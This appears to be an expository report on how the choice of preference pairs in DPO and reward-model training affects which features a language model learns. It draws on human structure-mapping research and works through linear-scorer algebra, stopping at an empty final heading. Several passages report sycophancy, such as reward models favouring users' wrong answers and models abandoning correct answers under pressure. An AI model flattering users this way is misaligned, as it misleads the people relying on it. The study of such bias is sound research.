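# Choosing comparison pairs that teach a distinction which generalizes: lessons from human learning and tests on language models

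## What a comparison pair is and what a model can learn from it

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Its developers then train it further to give answers that suit its users, and much of this later training uses comparisons. A person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better. The two responses and the mark make up a preference pair.

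People also learn from comparisons. A forager who sees an edible mushroom next to an inedible one can learn something that neither would show alone. Psychologists have long studied which comparisons teach a distinction that people can apply to new cases that look different. Few experiments have tested these findings directly on models, so it is unclear whether they help in choosing preference pairs for a model.

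Developers use pairs because nobody can write down precisely what makes an answer good. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls preference data the "proxy signal" used in place of a precise definition. The sets are large. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on a family of open models, reports 245,898 pairs for one stage of training, and *Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centred models, reports more than 200,000, judged by a language model. Hardly anyone will read every pair in a set that size, so a lot depends on the method that produces them.

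### From a pair to a trained model

Training needs a way to turn marks into numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which assumes that every response has a score and that the gap between two scores fixes how often a judge will prefer one response to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives about 0.73, and a two-point lead gives about 0.88. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

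A reward model is a network that learns $r$ from preference pairs. Its developers train it so that its scores make the judges' choices as probable as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older procedure, the language model then writes new responses and the reward model scores them. Training pushes the language model towards high scores while keeping it close to its starting point.

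Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. It trains the language model on the pairs themselves by minimising a loss, which *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) sets out in two steps and which comes to this for a single pair:

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

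Here $\ell$ is the loss on one pair, and training lowers its average over the whole set. The preferred response, or winner, is $y_w$, and the rejected one, or loser, is $y_l$. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. So $g(y)$ measures, on a log scale, how much more likely the model has become to give response $y$, and the square bracket measures how much its preference for the winner over the loser has grown since training began. The positive constant $\beta$ scales this shift, so with a larger $\beta$ a smaller shift is enough to lower the loss, and the model stays closer to the frozen copy. At the first step the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss on every pair is $\log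 2$, about 0.69.

A reward model can score responses that appear in none of the comparison pairs. (A model trained with DPO has an implicit score of its own, but ordinary DPO trains only on the responses in its fixed set.) *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can use a reward model to grade text the language model has just written, to pick the best of several drafts or to filter data. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes using a reward model with DPO. The language model writes new pairs during training, and the reward model's confidence in the winner, say 55%, determines how strong a preference the pair teaches.

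The extra reach also spreads mistakes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, in an idealised version of RLHF, training makes a behaviour more common whenever it correlates with high reward among the starting model's own responses, whether or not anyone wanted it.

### Why one training set fits several rules

An intended feature is a property that makes a response better and that developers want the model to value, such as accuracy. A surface feature is a property, such as length or tone, that may go along with the better response in training but does not make it better. Papers often call intended features "causal" and surface features "spurious". *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for telling them apart. If a feature is a surface feature, changing it while holding the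 intended feature fixed should not change people's preferences.

Neither formula above contains this distinction. Suppose the more accurate response in every training pair is also the longer one. "Prefer the accurate response" and "prefer the longer response" then pick the same response every time, so learning either rule lowers the loss. Adding more pairs like these does not help. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions explain the same preference data however large the sample is, so a surface feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. The two rules give different answers only later, when the model compares a short accurate response with a long inaccurate one.

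Moya and colleagues constructed an example of this with invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while irrelevant features such as lobby size and number of employees were correlated with the better choice in training. After ordinary DPO, a language model chose correctly in 92% of new pairs from the same source. Accuracy fell to 74% when the irrelevant features were no longer correlated with the better choice, and to 64% when the correlation was reversed. Since 64% is still better than guessing, the model had evidently learned to use both the relevant and the irrelevant features. This mixture is probably the normal outcome, so reliance on a surface feature is a matter of degree.

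Length bias is the best-known real example. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) padded responses while trying to keep everything else the same, and the models they tested preferred the padded version in 60.1% of cases. The bias can also reverse. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured wordy answers to school mathematics problems. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, gave wordy answers lower scores and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one.

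Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, such as confirming a mistaken calculation. Fein and colleagues examined five reward models on questions that each model got right when the user suggested no answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, each of the five favored it in 24% to 63% of cases. In April 2025, OpenAI began to withdraw a ChatGPT update after three days because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

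There is little evidence that models learn to agree with users because judges like flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded the responses in three collections of human preferences for how far they agreed with the user. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%; in the rest, the two were equally agreeable. In another of the collections, Community Alignment, the gap almost vanished. Judges also tended to prefer agreement when it was warranted, for instance when the user had stated a fact correctly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that judges can reward agreement for good reasons and the data can still teach a broader link between agreeing and being rewarded, though they did not train a model on these pairs to check. For example,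 if most users in a training set have added up their figures correctly, a model would usually be rewarded for confirming the total without checking it.

The surface feature may also be one that no reader would notice. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied the open model OLMo-3-7B in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. The model gave up a correct answer under pressure from the user in 12% of trials before DPO and 32% after it. They found no overt sycophancy in the DPO training pairs, but in nearly half of them a large model had written the preferred response and a small model the rejected one. The large model was over twenty times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on those pairs alone gave a rate of 35%. Swapping their labels, so that the small model's responses were preferred, lowered the rate to 0.6%.

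### Four kinds of pair

The rest of this report uses one small example. A user's spreadsheet lists four invoices, for 120, 85, 240 and 60. The user writes that the total is 445 and asks whether that is right. The total is wrong because the formula missed the last row, and the correct figure is 505. The intended feature is pointing out the error, or candour for short, and the surface feature is the length of the reply.

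Each response below is either 10 or 30 words long, and the 20 extra words only describe what the user can already see. The last column gives the feature difference, which is the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's. Candour is scored as 1 or 0, and length is measured in words.

| Kind of pair | Preferred response | Rejected response | Feature difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss | "The total is wrong. The four invoices come to 505." | "The total is right. The four invoices come to 445." | candour +1, length 0 |
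| Equal-value (neither is better) | "The total is wrong. The four invoices come to 505." | "This spreadsheet lists invoices in column B. Each row holds one invoice, and the cell below them holds the total. The total is wrong. The four invoices come to 505." | candour 0, length −20 or +20, depending on the order |
| Confounded | "This spreadsheet lists invoices in column B. Each row holds one invoice, and the cell below them holds the total. The total is wrong. The four invoices come to 505." | "The total is right. The four invoices come to 445." | candour +1, length +20 |
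| Opposed | "The total is wrong. The four invoices come to 505." | "This spreadsheet lists invoices in column B. Each row holds one invoice, and the cell below them holds the total. The total is right. The four invoices come to 445." | candour +1, length −20 |

A model that favours only length gets every confounded pair right and every opposed pair wrong, and does no better than chance on the near-misses. A model that favours candour gets all three kinds right. On the equal-value pair, the second model should have no firm preference, while the first will always pick the padded version.

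Large collections contain both confounded and opposed pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from a widely used training set and found that when only one response used lists or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. If structure is the surface feature, that is nearly two confounded pairs for every opposed one. Opposed pairs also make good tests, and *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a set drawn from real votes in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted response.

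Near-miss and equal-value pairs usually have to be made deliberately. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) train reward models on both in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. They have a language model rewrite an answer to make one intended feature better or worse, and they add pairs labelled "tie". They acknowledge that a rewrite may also change surface features, so a near-miss pair made this way only approximates the one in the table.

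Even the near-miss pair doesn't distinguish the rule "point out errors" from the rule "contradict the user." To separate them, the training set also needs pairs about other spreadsheets, in which the user's total is correct and the better response confirms it.

### What would count as a successful prediction

Research on how people learn from contrasts may help predict which of these pairs teach a model to favour candour rather than length. In the near-miss pair, "right" and "wrong" fill the same slot in the same sentence. Psychologists call this an alignable difference, and people notice such differences more easily than a feature of one item that has no counterpart in the other. But a person who compares two responses may look for a reason why one is better, whereas DPO adjusts probabilities until a loss goes down, so much of what helps a person might make no difference to DPO.

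A fair trial would start by predicting, from the human research, which of two sets of pairs will teach candour better. Two copies of the same model would then train on equal numbers of pairs, one copy on each set. The prediction succeeds if the favoured copy picks the candid response more often in opposed pairs it has never seen, including pairs about other kinds of mistakes, such as a wrong date or a misread contract, without getting worse on ordinary pairs. Moya and colleagues summarize the first part of this test as accuracy when the surface feature matches the better response, minus accuracy when it matches the worse one. A pure candour rule scores 0 and a pure length rule scores 100 points. In their simulations with small neural networks, ordinary training left a gap of about 70 points.

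Some results could be mistaken for success. A model might learn to contradict every user, which testing it on correct spreadsheets would reveal, or to give long responses lower scores, as the newer reward models did. It might also replace one surface feature with another. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length during training, responses became shorter as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

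The model's behaviour also needs to be measured before it trains on the pairs, because they are not the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested five families of models and found that every base model, before any training on pairs, already shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt. Base models rarely dropped an answer after the user objected, but this behaviour appeared in every later version. The spreadsheet example concerns the first behaviour, because the user puts the claim in the prompt, while the OLMo results above concern the second. A set of pairs might well change one behaviour without changing the other.

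Another condition, and the hardest to meet, is that the findings on human learning must predict something that the mathematics of training leaves open. Adding opposed pairs weakens the link between length and the better response, and the loss function alone (discussed in a later section) predicts that a model will then rely less on length. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) likewise derives a rule for selecting informative pairs from statistics alone. The human findings would add something if they predicted, for example, that two training sets with the same link between length and quality will teach candour unequally because the members of each pair are more alike in one set than in the other.

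## How people find the differences that matter when they compare two cases

The idea that one set of pairs might teach candour better than another because its responses are more alike comes from research on how people compare things. The psychologist Dedre Gentner published the main theory in that research, structure-mapping, in 1983 to explain analogies, and she and others later extended it to ordinary similarity. The theory explains why someone comparing two cases notices some differences at once and overlooks others.

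### Why people match relations

Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, argued that the strength of an analogy can't be measured by counting the features two things share and subtracting the ones they don't. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something. It doesn't matter to the analogy that both tend to be cylindrical or that they differ in size and colour.

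Gentner assumed that people represent a case as objects, their attributes, and the relations between them. An attribute describes one object, as in YELLOW(sun). A relation links two or more objects, as in REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun). A higher-order relation links other relations, as when the sun attracting the planet *causes* the planet to revolve around the sun. The notation describes how someone thinks about a situation, so two people may represent the same situation differently.

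People compare two cases by matching the parts of one with the parts of the other, and two constraints limit these matches. Under one-to-one correspondence, each part has at most one partner. Under parallel connectivity, if two relations match, the things they relate must match too. Gentner and Markman (2005) give the example of Mary loving John and Rover loving Sarah. Anyone who matches the two loving relations has to match Mary with Rover and John with Sarah. Almost all theories of analogy accept these constraints, although some treat them as strict rules and others as pressures that a match may partly violate.

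Usually several sets of correspondences satisfy both constraints. Gentner proposed that people then prefer a connected system of relations to a collection of separate ones, which she called the systematicity principle. Her example is the comparison of an atom to the solar system. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planets, yet people carry only the first relation over to the nucleus and its electrons. Mass belongs to a system in which every quantity constrains the others:

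$$F = G\,\frac{m_s m_p}{R^2} = m_s a_s = m_p a_p$$

Here $F$ is the attraction between sun and planet, $G$ is a constant, $m_s$ and $m_p$ are their masses, $R$ is the distance between them, and $a_s$ and $a_p$ are their accelerations. The lighter body has the larger acceleration, so if the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would revolve around it. Temperature is not in the equation, so changing it would affect none of these relations. Gentner didn't assume that people know the equation. A vague sense that mass, force and motion depend on one another is often enough.

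In the invoice example, length is an attribute of the reply alone, but candour depends on connected relations. The reply contradicts the user because the user's claim conflicts with the invoices. If people favour connected relations, they will more readily see candour as the difference that matters. The DPO loss has no such preference built in, though a model may have learned one from its earlier training on text.

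### The three stages of the Structure-Mapping Engine

The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) is a program that finds the deepest match without knowing in advance what the comparison is about. Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner built it to explore the theory and described it in *The Structure-Mapping Engine* (1989). *Similarity and the development of rules* (Gentner and Medina, 1998) divides SME's process into three stages.

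*Structural Alignment in Comparison* (Gentner and Markman, 1994) includes a simple pair of pictures. The left picture has a striped circle above a checked square, and also a triangle. The right picture has a striped square above a checked circle, and no triangle.

In the first stage, the program matches every description that occurs in both pictures, whether or not the matches agree with one another.

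| Shared description | Left picture | Right picture |
|---|---|---|
| above | circle above square | square above circle |
| striped | circle | square |
| checked | square | circle |
| circular | circle | circle |
| square | square | square |

These matches conflict. The stripes pair the left circle with the right square, while its shape pairs it with the right circle.

In the second stage, the program groups the matches into clusters that satisfy the two constraints. Matching the two "above" relations also matches their objects, so the upper shapes form one pair and the lower shapes another. A match on a single attribute forms its own small cluster.

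In the third stage, the program merges compatible clusters into complete alignments. This example has two. One pairs the shapes by position and includes the matches for "above", "striped" and "checked". The other pairs circle with circle and square with square, and includes only those two shape matches. The program gives the first alignment a higher score.

The score depends on how deeply the matches are connected as well as how many there are, because each match adds a fraction of its own score to the matches beneath it. For example, if every match starts with one point and the fraction is half, three unconnected matches score 3 points in total. If the three form a chain, with each taking the next as its argument, they score 1, 1.5 and 1.75, for a total of 4.25. Matches that form a causal chain can therefore score higher than the same number of unconnected matches.

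People sometimes match two cases by their similar objects rather than by the relations between those objects. Both children and adults find comparisons hardest to align when similar objects play different roles, which Gentner and Medina call a cross-mapping. Adults normally prefer to match by relations but match by objects when short of time. People who label preference pairs in a hurry may well do the same, since two replies can share most of their words and give opposite verdicts.

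### Alignable and nonalignable differences

Once a person has aligned two cases, the remaining differences are either alignable or nonalignable. In the pictures, which are aligned by position, the circle on top in one and the square on top in the other are an alignable difference because they fill the same role. The triangle is a nonalignable difference because nothing in the right picture corresponds to it.

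Which differences between two cases are alignable depends on how someone matches them. Someone who matched the pictures by shape would instead find that the circle is at the top in one picture and at the bottom in the other.

The near-miss pair about the invoices has two alignable differences, "right" versus "wrong" and 505 versus 445. In the confounded pair, the candid reply also has two sentences describing the spreadsheet, which are a nonalignable difference because nothing in the other reply corresponds to them.

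DPO has nothing that corresponds to roles, but it does have a crude alignment by position. A language model computes the log-probability of a response as a sum over its words (strictly, over tokens, which are words or pieces of words):

$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The probability of each word $y_t$ depends on the prompt $x$ and on the words before it, $y_{<t}$. Both responses in the near-miss pair begin with "The total is", so the terms for those words are equal and cancel when the loss subtracts one response's terms from the other's. The next terms compare "wrong" with "right" in the same context. After that, the contexts differ, so even the terms for the shared words "The four invoices come to" no longer cancel exactly. In the confounded pair, the responses differ from the first word, so they have no shared opening to cancel, though a person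 could still easily match the two sentences about the total.

Near-miss pairs are therefore a special case in the arithmetic too, but for a different reason than in structure-mapping. If a pair differed only in its last word, a person could align it easily and nearly all of its terms would cancel. Moving that difference to the first word would change little for a person, but the model would process everything after it in a different context. Comparing the two kinds of pair could test whether models benefit from alignment by role or only from shared openings.

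### Similar pairs make differences easier to find

Gentner and Markman used the theory to predict that people would name a difference more easily between a hotel and a motel than between a hotel and a tape deck. The prediction is surprising because almost anything true of a hotel is false of a tape deck. But a hotel and a motel share more roles in which a difference can appear, which should make the task easier if people find differences by aligning the two things.

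In the first experiment, Gentner and Markman gave 32 undergraduates a sheet with 40 pairs of words, half similar and half dissimilar. The students had five minutes to write one difference for as many pairs as they could, starting with the easiest. The same words appeared in both kinds of pair across two versions of the sheet, so easily described words could not favour one kind. Another 40 students rated the pairs for similarity out of 9, giving the similar pairs an average of 7.00 and the dissimilar pairs 1.67.

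Students might have answered more of the similar pairs just because those pairs caught their attention. So in the second experiment, 24 students saw only similar pairs and another 24 saw only dissimilar ones, with 40 pairs on each sheet.

| Average number of differences per person | Similar pairs | Dissimilar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, all | 11.44 | 5.88 |
| Experiment 1, alignable | 8.97 | 3.88 |
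| Experiment 1, nonalignable | 2.47 | 2.00 |
| Experiment 2, all | 18.42 | 13.79 |
| Experiment 2, alignable | 15.63 | 11.54 |
| Experiment 2, nonalignable | 2.79 | 2.25 |

In both experiments, about nine-tenths of the additional differences were alignable, and the small gaps in nonalignable differences were not statistically significant. The advantage of similar pairs shrank from nearly twice as many differences to about a third more when students could not choose between similar and dissimilar pairs. Some of the advantage in the first experiment probably came from students skipping the dissimilar pairs, but skipping can't explain the advantage in the second.

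The kinds of difference people named also depended on how similar the pair was. For dissimilar pairs in the first experiment, 65% of the answers concerned what the things were for or what category they belonged to. For similar pairs, those two kinds made up a much smaller share, and people also mentioned parts, size, location, power source, age and temperature. Nobody in these experiments compared replies, but if the same holds for text, a person comparing two very different replies may say only that one is more helpful, while someone comparing two similar replies can point to the figure that is wrong.

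Similar pairs don't always produce more differences. In an experiment Markman and Gentner published in 1993, people listed what pairs of words had in common and how they differed. They listed about as many differences for similar pairs as for dissimilar ones, but similar pairs had more alignable differences and dissimilar pairs had more nonalignable ones. Pairs with more commonalities also had more alignable differences. In the 1994 task, people had to give one easy difference at a time under time pressure, so the task mainly measured how readily a first difference came to mind.

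The evidence so far is only a correlation between similarity and the ease of finding differences, and similar pairs may be easier for some other reason. A 2001 experiment by Gentner and Gunn, described in *Structural Alignment and Linguistic Contrast Help Children Learn a Key Principle*, tests more directly whether looking for what two things share makes it easier to say how they differ. Half of the participants named something that the members of each of 20 pairs had in common, such as that a tree and a child both grow. The other half named a link between them, such as that a child can climb a tree. Everyone then listed differences for as many pairs as they could from a list of the same 20 pairs and 20 new ones. Those who had looked for commonalities listed significantly more differences for the old pairs than for the new ones.

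Young children show the same pattern. In *Effects of Language and Similarity on Comparison Processing*, Gelman, Raman and Gentner (2009) ran two studies with a total of 132 participants, asking four-year-olds and adults to name commonalities or differences. In both age groups, similar pairs produced more commonalities and more alignable differences. Generic language, which concerns a whole kind, as in "cats have sharp teeth", led people to mention relatively more deep properties than specific language did. Generic wording worked especially well when combined with similar pairs.

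In these tasks, any true difference counted as a correct answer. A labeller has to find the difference that makes one reply better, and a learner has to apply it to new cases. Noticing differences easily may help with both, but only experiments that teach people a category, including those with near-miss pairs, can show that it does.

### What people learn from an alignment

Suppose the user with the spreadsheet also runs a shop, where a clerk counting the stock skips the top shelf and reports a total that is too low. The two cases have few objects in common, but a person who aligns them pairs the formula with the clerk and the missing row with the skipped shelf. In both cases, something went uncounted, and this made the total too low. According to Gentner's *Analogy* (2025), an encyclopedia entry on the field, this shared structure becomes more salient, and people may retain it as an abstract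 schema, especially if it has a name. Gentner and Medina argue that with repeated comparisons, variables can replace the particular objects until the schema works as a rule.

People also draw inferences from an alignment. If the user corrected the spreadsheet by adding the missing row, a person will readily suppose that counting the top shelf will correct the stock figure. SME produces such an inference when one case contains a relation that connects to the shared structure and the other case lacks it. The inference may be false, since the clerk may also have counted another shelf twice, so people still have to check it against what they know about the shop.

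Differences within the shared structure, called alignable differences, also stand out, and people may remember them better. *The Effects of Alignability on Memory* (Markman and Gentner, 1997) tested whether people store alignable differences more readily than nonalignable ones. *Clarifying the Role of Alignability in Similarity Comparisons* (Jameson, Gentner and colleagues, 2005) cites it as evidence that alignable differences make better memory cues. People also tend to give alignable differences more weight when choosing between options, which matters for labelling.

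Finally, a comparison can change how people describe the cases. Gentner and Forbus (2025) give the example "Fido raced around after Fluffy. Likewise, Mary repeatedly texted Fred." Racing and texting are different actions, but a reader may redescribe both as pursuing. Similarly, a formula that misses a row and a clerk who skips a shelf can both be described as leaving something out. Redescription works only if the two relations share a core of identical meaning. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, list other ways to redescribe a case, such as grouping objects that play the same role or restating "smaller than" as "larger than" with the order reversed.

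The near-miss pair about the invoices also fits the rule "contradict the user", so a person would have to compare it with a second pair, about another claim, and find what the two better replies have in common. DPO never makes this second comparison explicitly. Its loss has a separate term for each pair, and what the pairs share affects the model only because every term changes the same parameters.

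A person who has formed a schema may also fail to think of it when it would help. In a 2015 experiment by Trench and Minervino, which Gentner recounts, participants had to argue for a course of action by analogy. They had all seen popular films, such as *Jurassic Park*, whose plots would have made suitable analogies. When the situation resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when it had the same structure but looked different. This limit may not apply in the same form to a trained model, which doesn't have to recall a particular training pair to use what it learned. The model could still have tied what it learned to surface features, for example by being candid only about things that look like spreadsheets.

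### Can an extra item outweigh a changed one?

Structure-mapping also predicts that an alignable difference lowers the perceived similarity of two things more than a nonalignable one does, other things being equal. Markman and Gentner tested this in 1996 with a drawing of an archer aiming at a target. One variant replaced the target with a bird, and another kept the target and added a bird. People judged the first variant less similar to the original. However, the first variant also removed the target, which could account for part of the result.

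Estes and Hasson (2004), in *The importance of being nonalignable*, found the opposite with simple shapes. A typical original was a shaded square above an unshaded circle. One alternative kept both shapes and added a triangle at the side. The other still had two shapes, but with a change to an attribute of one shape or to their arrangement. People chose the changed version as more similar to the original, so adding the triangle evidently reduced the similarity more than the change did.

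In the second experiment, people rated the similarity of pairs of figures. Replacing the circle with a triangle lowered the ratings more than replacing it with an oval. When the oval or triangle was only added at the side, the choice of shape made no difference to the ratings. Both results fit structure-mapping, but the lower overall ratings for figures with an added shape do not fit it.

Jameson and colleagues replied that people had treated the number of shapes as something to align. Two shapes against three is then an alignable difference, and the changed version matches the original better because it also has two. They repeated the first experiment with 37 undergraduates and asked them to explain each choice. The students picked the two-shape alternative 76% of the time, much as before. Those who mentioned number tended to pick the two-shape alternative (a correlation of 0.43), and those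 who mentioned the extra shape tended to pick the alternative that contained it (0.38). This suggests that students noticed the extra shape, but it did not determine most of their choices.

The correlations are moderate, and people's explanations of their choices may not describe how they made them. A second experiment, with 56 undergraduates, provides better support. The original was now a three-by-three grid of shapes. One alternative had a different shape in one position, and the other had an extra shape outside the grid. This time students chose the alternative with the extra shape 81% of the time, and only one student mentioned number.

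The reversal shows that an extra item doesn't always outweigh a changed one, but the reason is unclear because the grid differed from the earlier figures in two ways. It had more structure, and going from nine shapes to ten is a smaller proportional change than going from two to three. Jameson and colleagues acknowledge this. Their reply also creates a problem for the theory, because if an added object can count as an alignable difference in number, the theory has to predict when it will. They propose that number matters more when the cases share little structure, when the proportional change is large, and when there are few enough objects to take in at a glance.

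Length raises the same problem in preference pairs. The 20 words of padding in the confounded pair are nonalignable as sentences, because nothing in the shorter reply corresponds to them, so a labeller might overlook them. But every reply has a length, so 30 words against 10 is also an alignable difference, and a proportionally large one. Adding 20 words to a 300-word reply would be much less noticeable. If the shape experiments apply to text at all, labellers are most likely to judge by length when replies are short and have little structure.

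### Who decides what the objects and relations are?

In 1992 Chalmers, French and Hofstadter objected that a programmer divides each case into objects, attributes and relations before SME starts, and usually chooses the ones that matter. They argued that producing this description is the hard part of analogy, and that people revise their descriptions while they compare.

The answer to a letter puzzle depends on how the solver describes the change. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *lmn* change to? Someone who describes the change as "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet" will answer *lmo*, while someone who describes it as "replace the last letter with *d*" will answer *lmd*. Petersen and colleagues note that both rules are valid. Copycat, a program Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell developed for puzzles like this, builds its descriptions during the comparison.

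Researchers on Gentner's side accept part of the criticism. Gentner and Medina write that comparison is not the chief or only source of representations, which also come from direct experience and from other people. Comparison then enriches or abstracts them. Jameson and colleagues likewise say that the input depends on a person's knowledge and goals, which the comparison process need not control, and they call this answer "unsatisfying". Keith Holyoak, another theorist, defined analogy as similarity with respect to a goal.

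Redescription is a stronger reply because it lets representations change during a comparison. Gentner and Forbus can explain how a reader gets from racing and texting to pursuing, but they still have to assume that the reader represents both as actions directed at someone. A reader who represented the first sentence only as being about a dog would have nothing to match with Mary's texts.

I would not expect a developer to escape this difficulty by writing better pairs.

 

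A near-miss pair makes the contrast between "wrong" and "right" stand out, but a labeller may see this as a difference in accuracy or in politeness, and the two readings lead to different rules. The instructions can specify which reading applies. DPO conveys only which response was preferred, so the contrast the model learns depends on the representations it already has and on the other pairs in the set.

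## How the mix of pairs decides which features a model relies on

The other pairs in the set matter because training adds up every pair's contribution. The rule a model ends up closest to depends on which other features distinguish winners from losers across the set, how often they do so, and by how much. For a simple enough scorer, this sum can be calculated with school algebra.

### What a single pair changes

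A linear scorer describes each response by a fixed list of features, such as candour and length, multiplies each feature by a weight, and adds up the results. Moya and colleagues analyse a language model of this kind, in which the probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of its score. Under that assumption, the DPO loss on one pair becomes

$$\ell = -\log\sigma(z), \qquad z = \beta\,\tilde\theta\cdot\Delta\phi$$

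Here $\Delta\phi$ is the feature difference, the winner's features minus the loser's, and $\tilde\theta$ is the list of how much each weight has changed since training began. Their dot product, found by multiplying each weight change by the matching feature difference and adding up the products, is the margin $z$. It measures how much training has moved the scorer towards the winner. A linear reward model has the same loss with $\beta = 1$ and starting weights of zero, so the results below apply to it too.

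Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient, which is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\,\Delta\phi$$

Everything in front of $\Delta\phi$ is a single number for the whole pair, so each step changes the weights in proportion to the feature differences. If length is measured in units of 20 words, the confounded pair about the invoices differs by 1 in candour and 1 in length, and a step on it raises both weights equally. A feature that is the same in both replies has a difference of zero, so its weight doesn't change.

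The factor in front, $1-\sigma(z)$, changes during training. It is 0.5 when the margin is zero and falls to about 0.05 when the margin reaches 3. A scorer that already uses length to rank a confounded pair correctly will therefore learn little more about candour from it.

A person might overlook the padding in the confounded pair because it is a nonalignable difference, meaning that nothing in the other reply corresponds to it. A linear scorer has no alignment step, so such a difference counts as much as an alignable one of the same size. Shared content also helps a person see how two replies differ, but it cancels out when the scorer compares them. This contrast is an inference from comparing an equation for an idealised scorer with experiments in which people listed differences.

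### Where the weights settle

The gradient for one pair gives the direction of one step. To find where many steps lead, Moya and colleagues make two assumptions. The features stay fixed while training changes only their weights, and the margins stay small. For small margins, $1-\sigma(z)$ is close to $\tfrac12 - \tfrac z4$. The error is below 0.02 for margins between −1 and 1, and below 0.12 for margins between −2 and 2. Substituting this into the gradient and averaging over the training set gives

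$$\nabla_\theta L \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\tilde\theta$$

where $L$ is the average loss, $\mu$ is the average feature difference, and $\Sigma$ is the matrix of second moments, meaning the averages of the products of the differences. The first term pushes the weights along the average difference. The second pushes back harder as the weights move. They balance when

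$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

With one intended and one surface feature, this is a pair of ordinary equations. Write $c$ and $s$ for the intended and surface differences in a pair, $E[\cdot]$ for an average over the training set, and $w_c$ and $w_s$ for the changes in the two weights, measured in units of $2/\beta$:

$$E[c^2]\,w_c + E[cs]\,w_s = E[c]$$
$$E[cs]\,w_c + E[s^2]\,w_s = E[s]$$

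These are the equations for a least-squares fit in which every pair has the same target, a combined score difference of 1. A surface feature that gives the winner the same advantage in every pair fits this target perfectly. It can therefore displace an intended feature whose advantage varies in size and so fits less well, even though the winner is better on the intended feature every time.

### Mean bias and leakage

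Solving the two equations for the surface weight gives

$$w_s = \frac{E[c^2]\,E[s] - E[cs]\,E[c]}{E[c^2]\,E[s^2] - E[cs]^2}$$

The denominator is positive unless one difference is always the same multiple of the other. The numerator has two terms, one for each of the two ways that Moya and colleagues show a scorer comes to rely on a surface feature.

They call the first route mean spurious bias (mean bias for short). It occurs when winners have more of the surface feature on average, so that $E[s]$ is not zero, for example when a wordier model writes most of the winners. Mean bias acts from the first step of training, when all the margins are zero and the weights therefore move straight along $\mu$.

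In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, Im and Li (2024) found a similar first step in a language model. They used DPO to teach Llama-2-7B whether to answer yes or no when asked if it would say a given statement. Each trait, such as agreeableness, had 500 statements that fitted it and 500 that did not. They trained only the model's last layer, so the features feeding into it stayed fixed, as the linear analysis requires. For each trait, they took the gap between the model's average internal representations of the two groups of statements, and they proved that the first update is proportional to the average of these gaps. The loss also fell faster for traits with wider gaps. Their argument does not depend on whether a trait is desirable, so a model could well learn a strongly represented surface feature faster at first than a subtler intended one.

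The second route is leakage, which occurs when the surface difference tends to rise or fall as the intended difference grows. It can occur even if winners have no more of the surface feature on average. Suppose half the pairs have a difference of (1, 1), with the intended feature first and length second, and half have (0.5, −1). Winners are longer half the time and shorter half the time, so $E[s] = 0$. The equations still give weights of (4/3, −1/3), so the scorer has learned to favour short replies. The negative weight lowers the score difference in the pairs with the larger intended difference and raises it in the others, so that every pair meets the target of 1. If a reply is longer by 1 but better by only 0.1, this scorer will pick the worse reply.

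A developer therefore needs to check both that winners and losers have the same average length and that the length difference within a pair doesn't vary with how much better the winner is.

### A worked example

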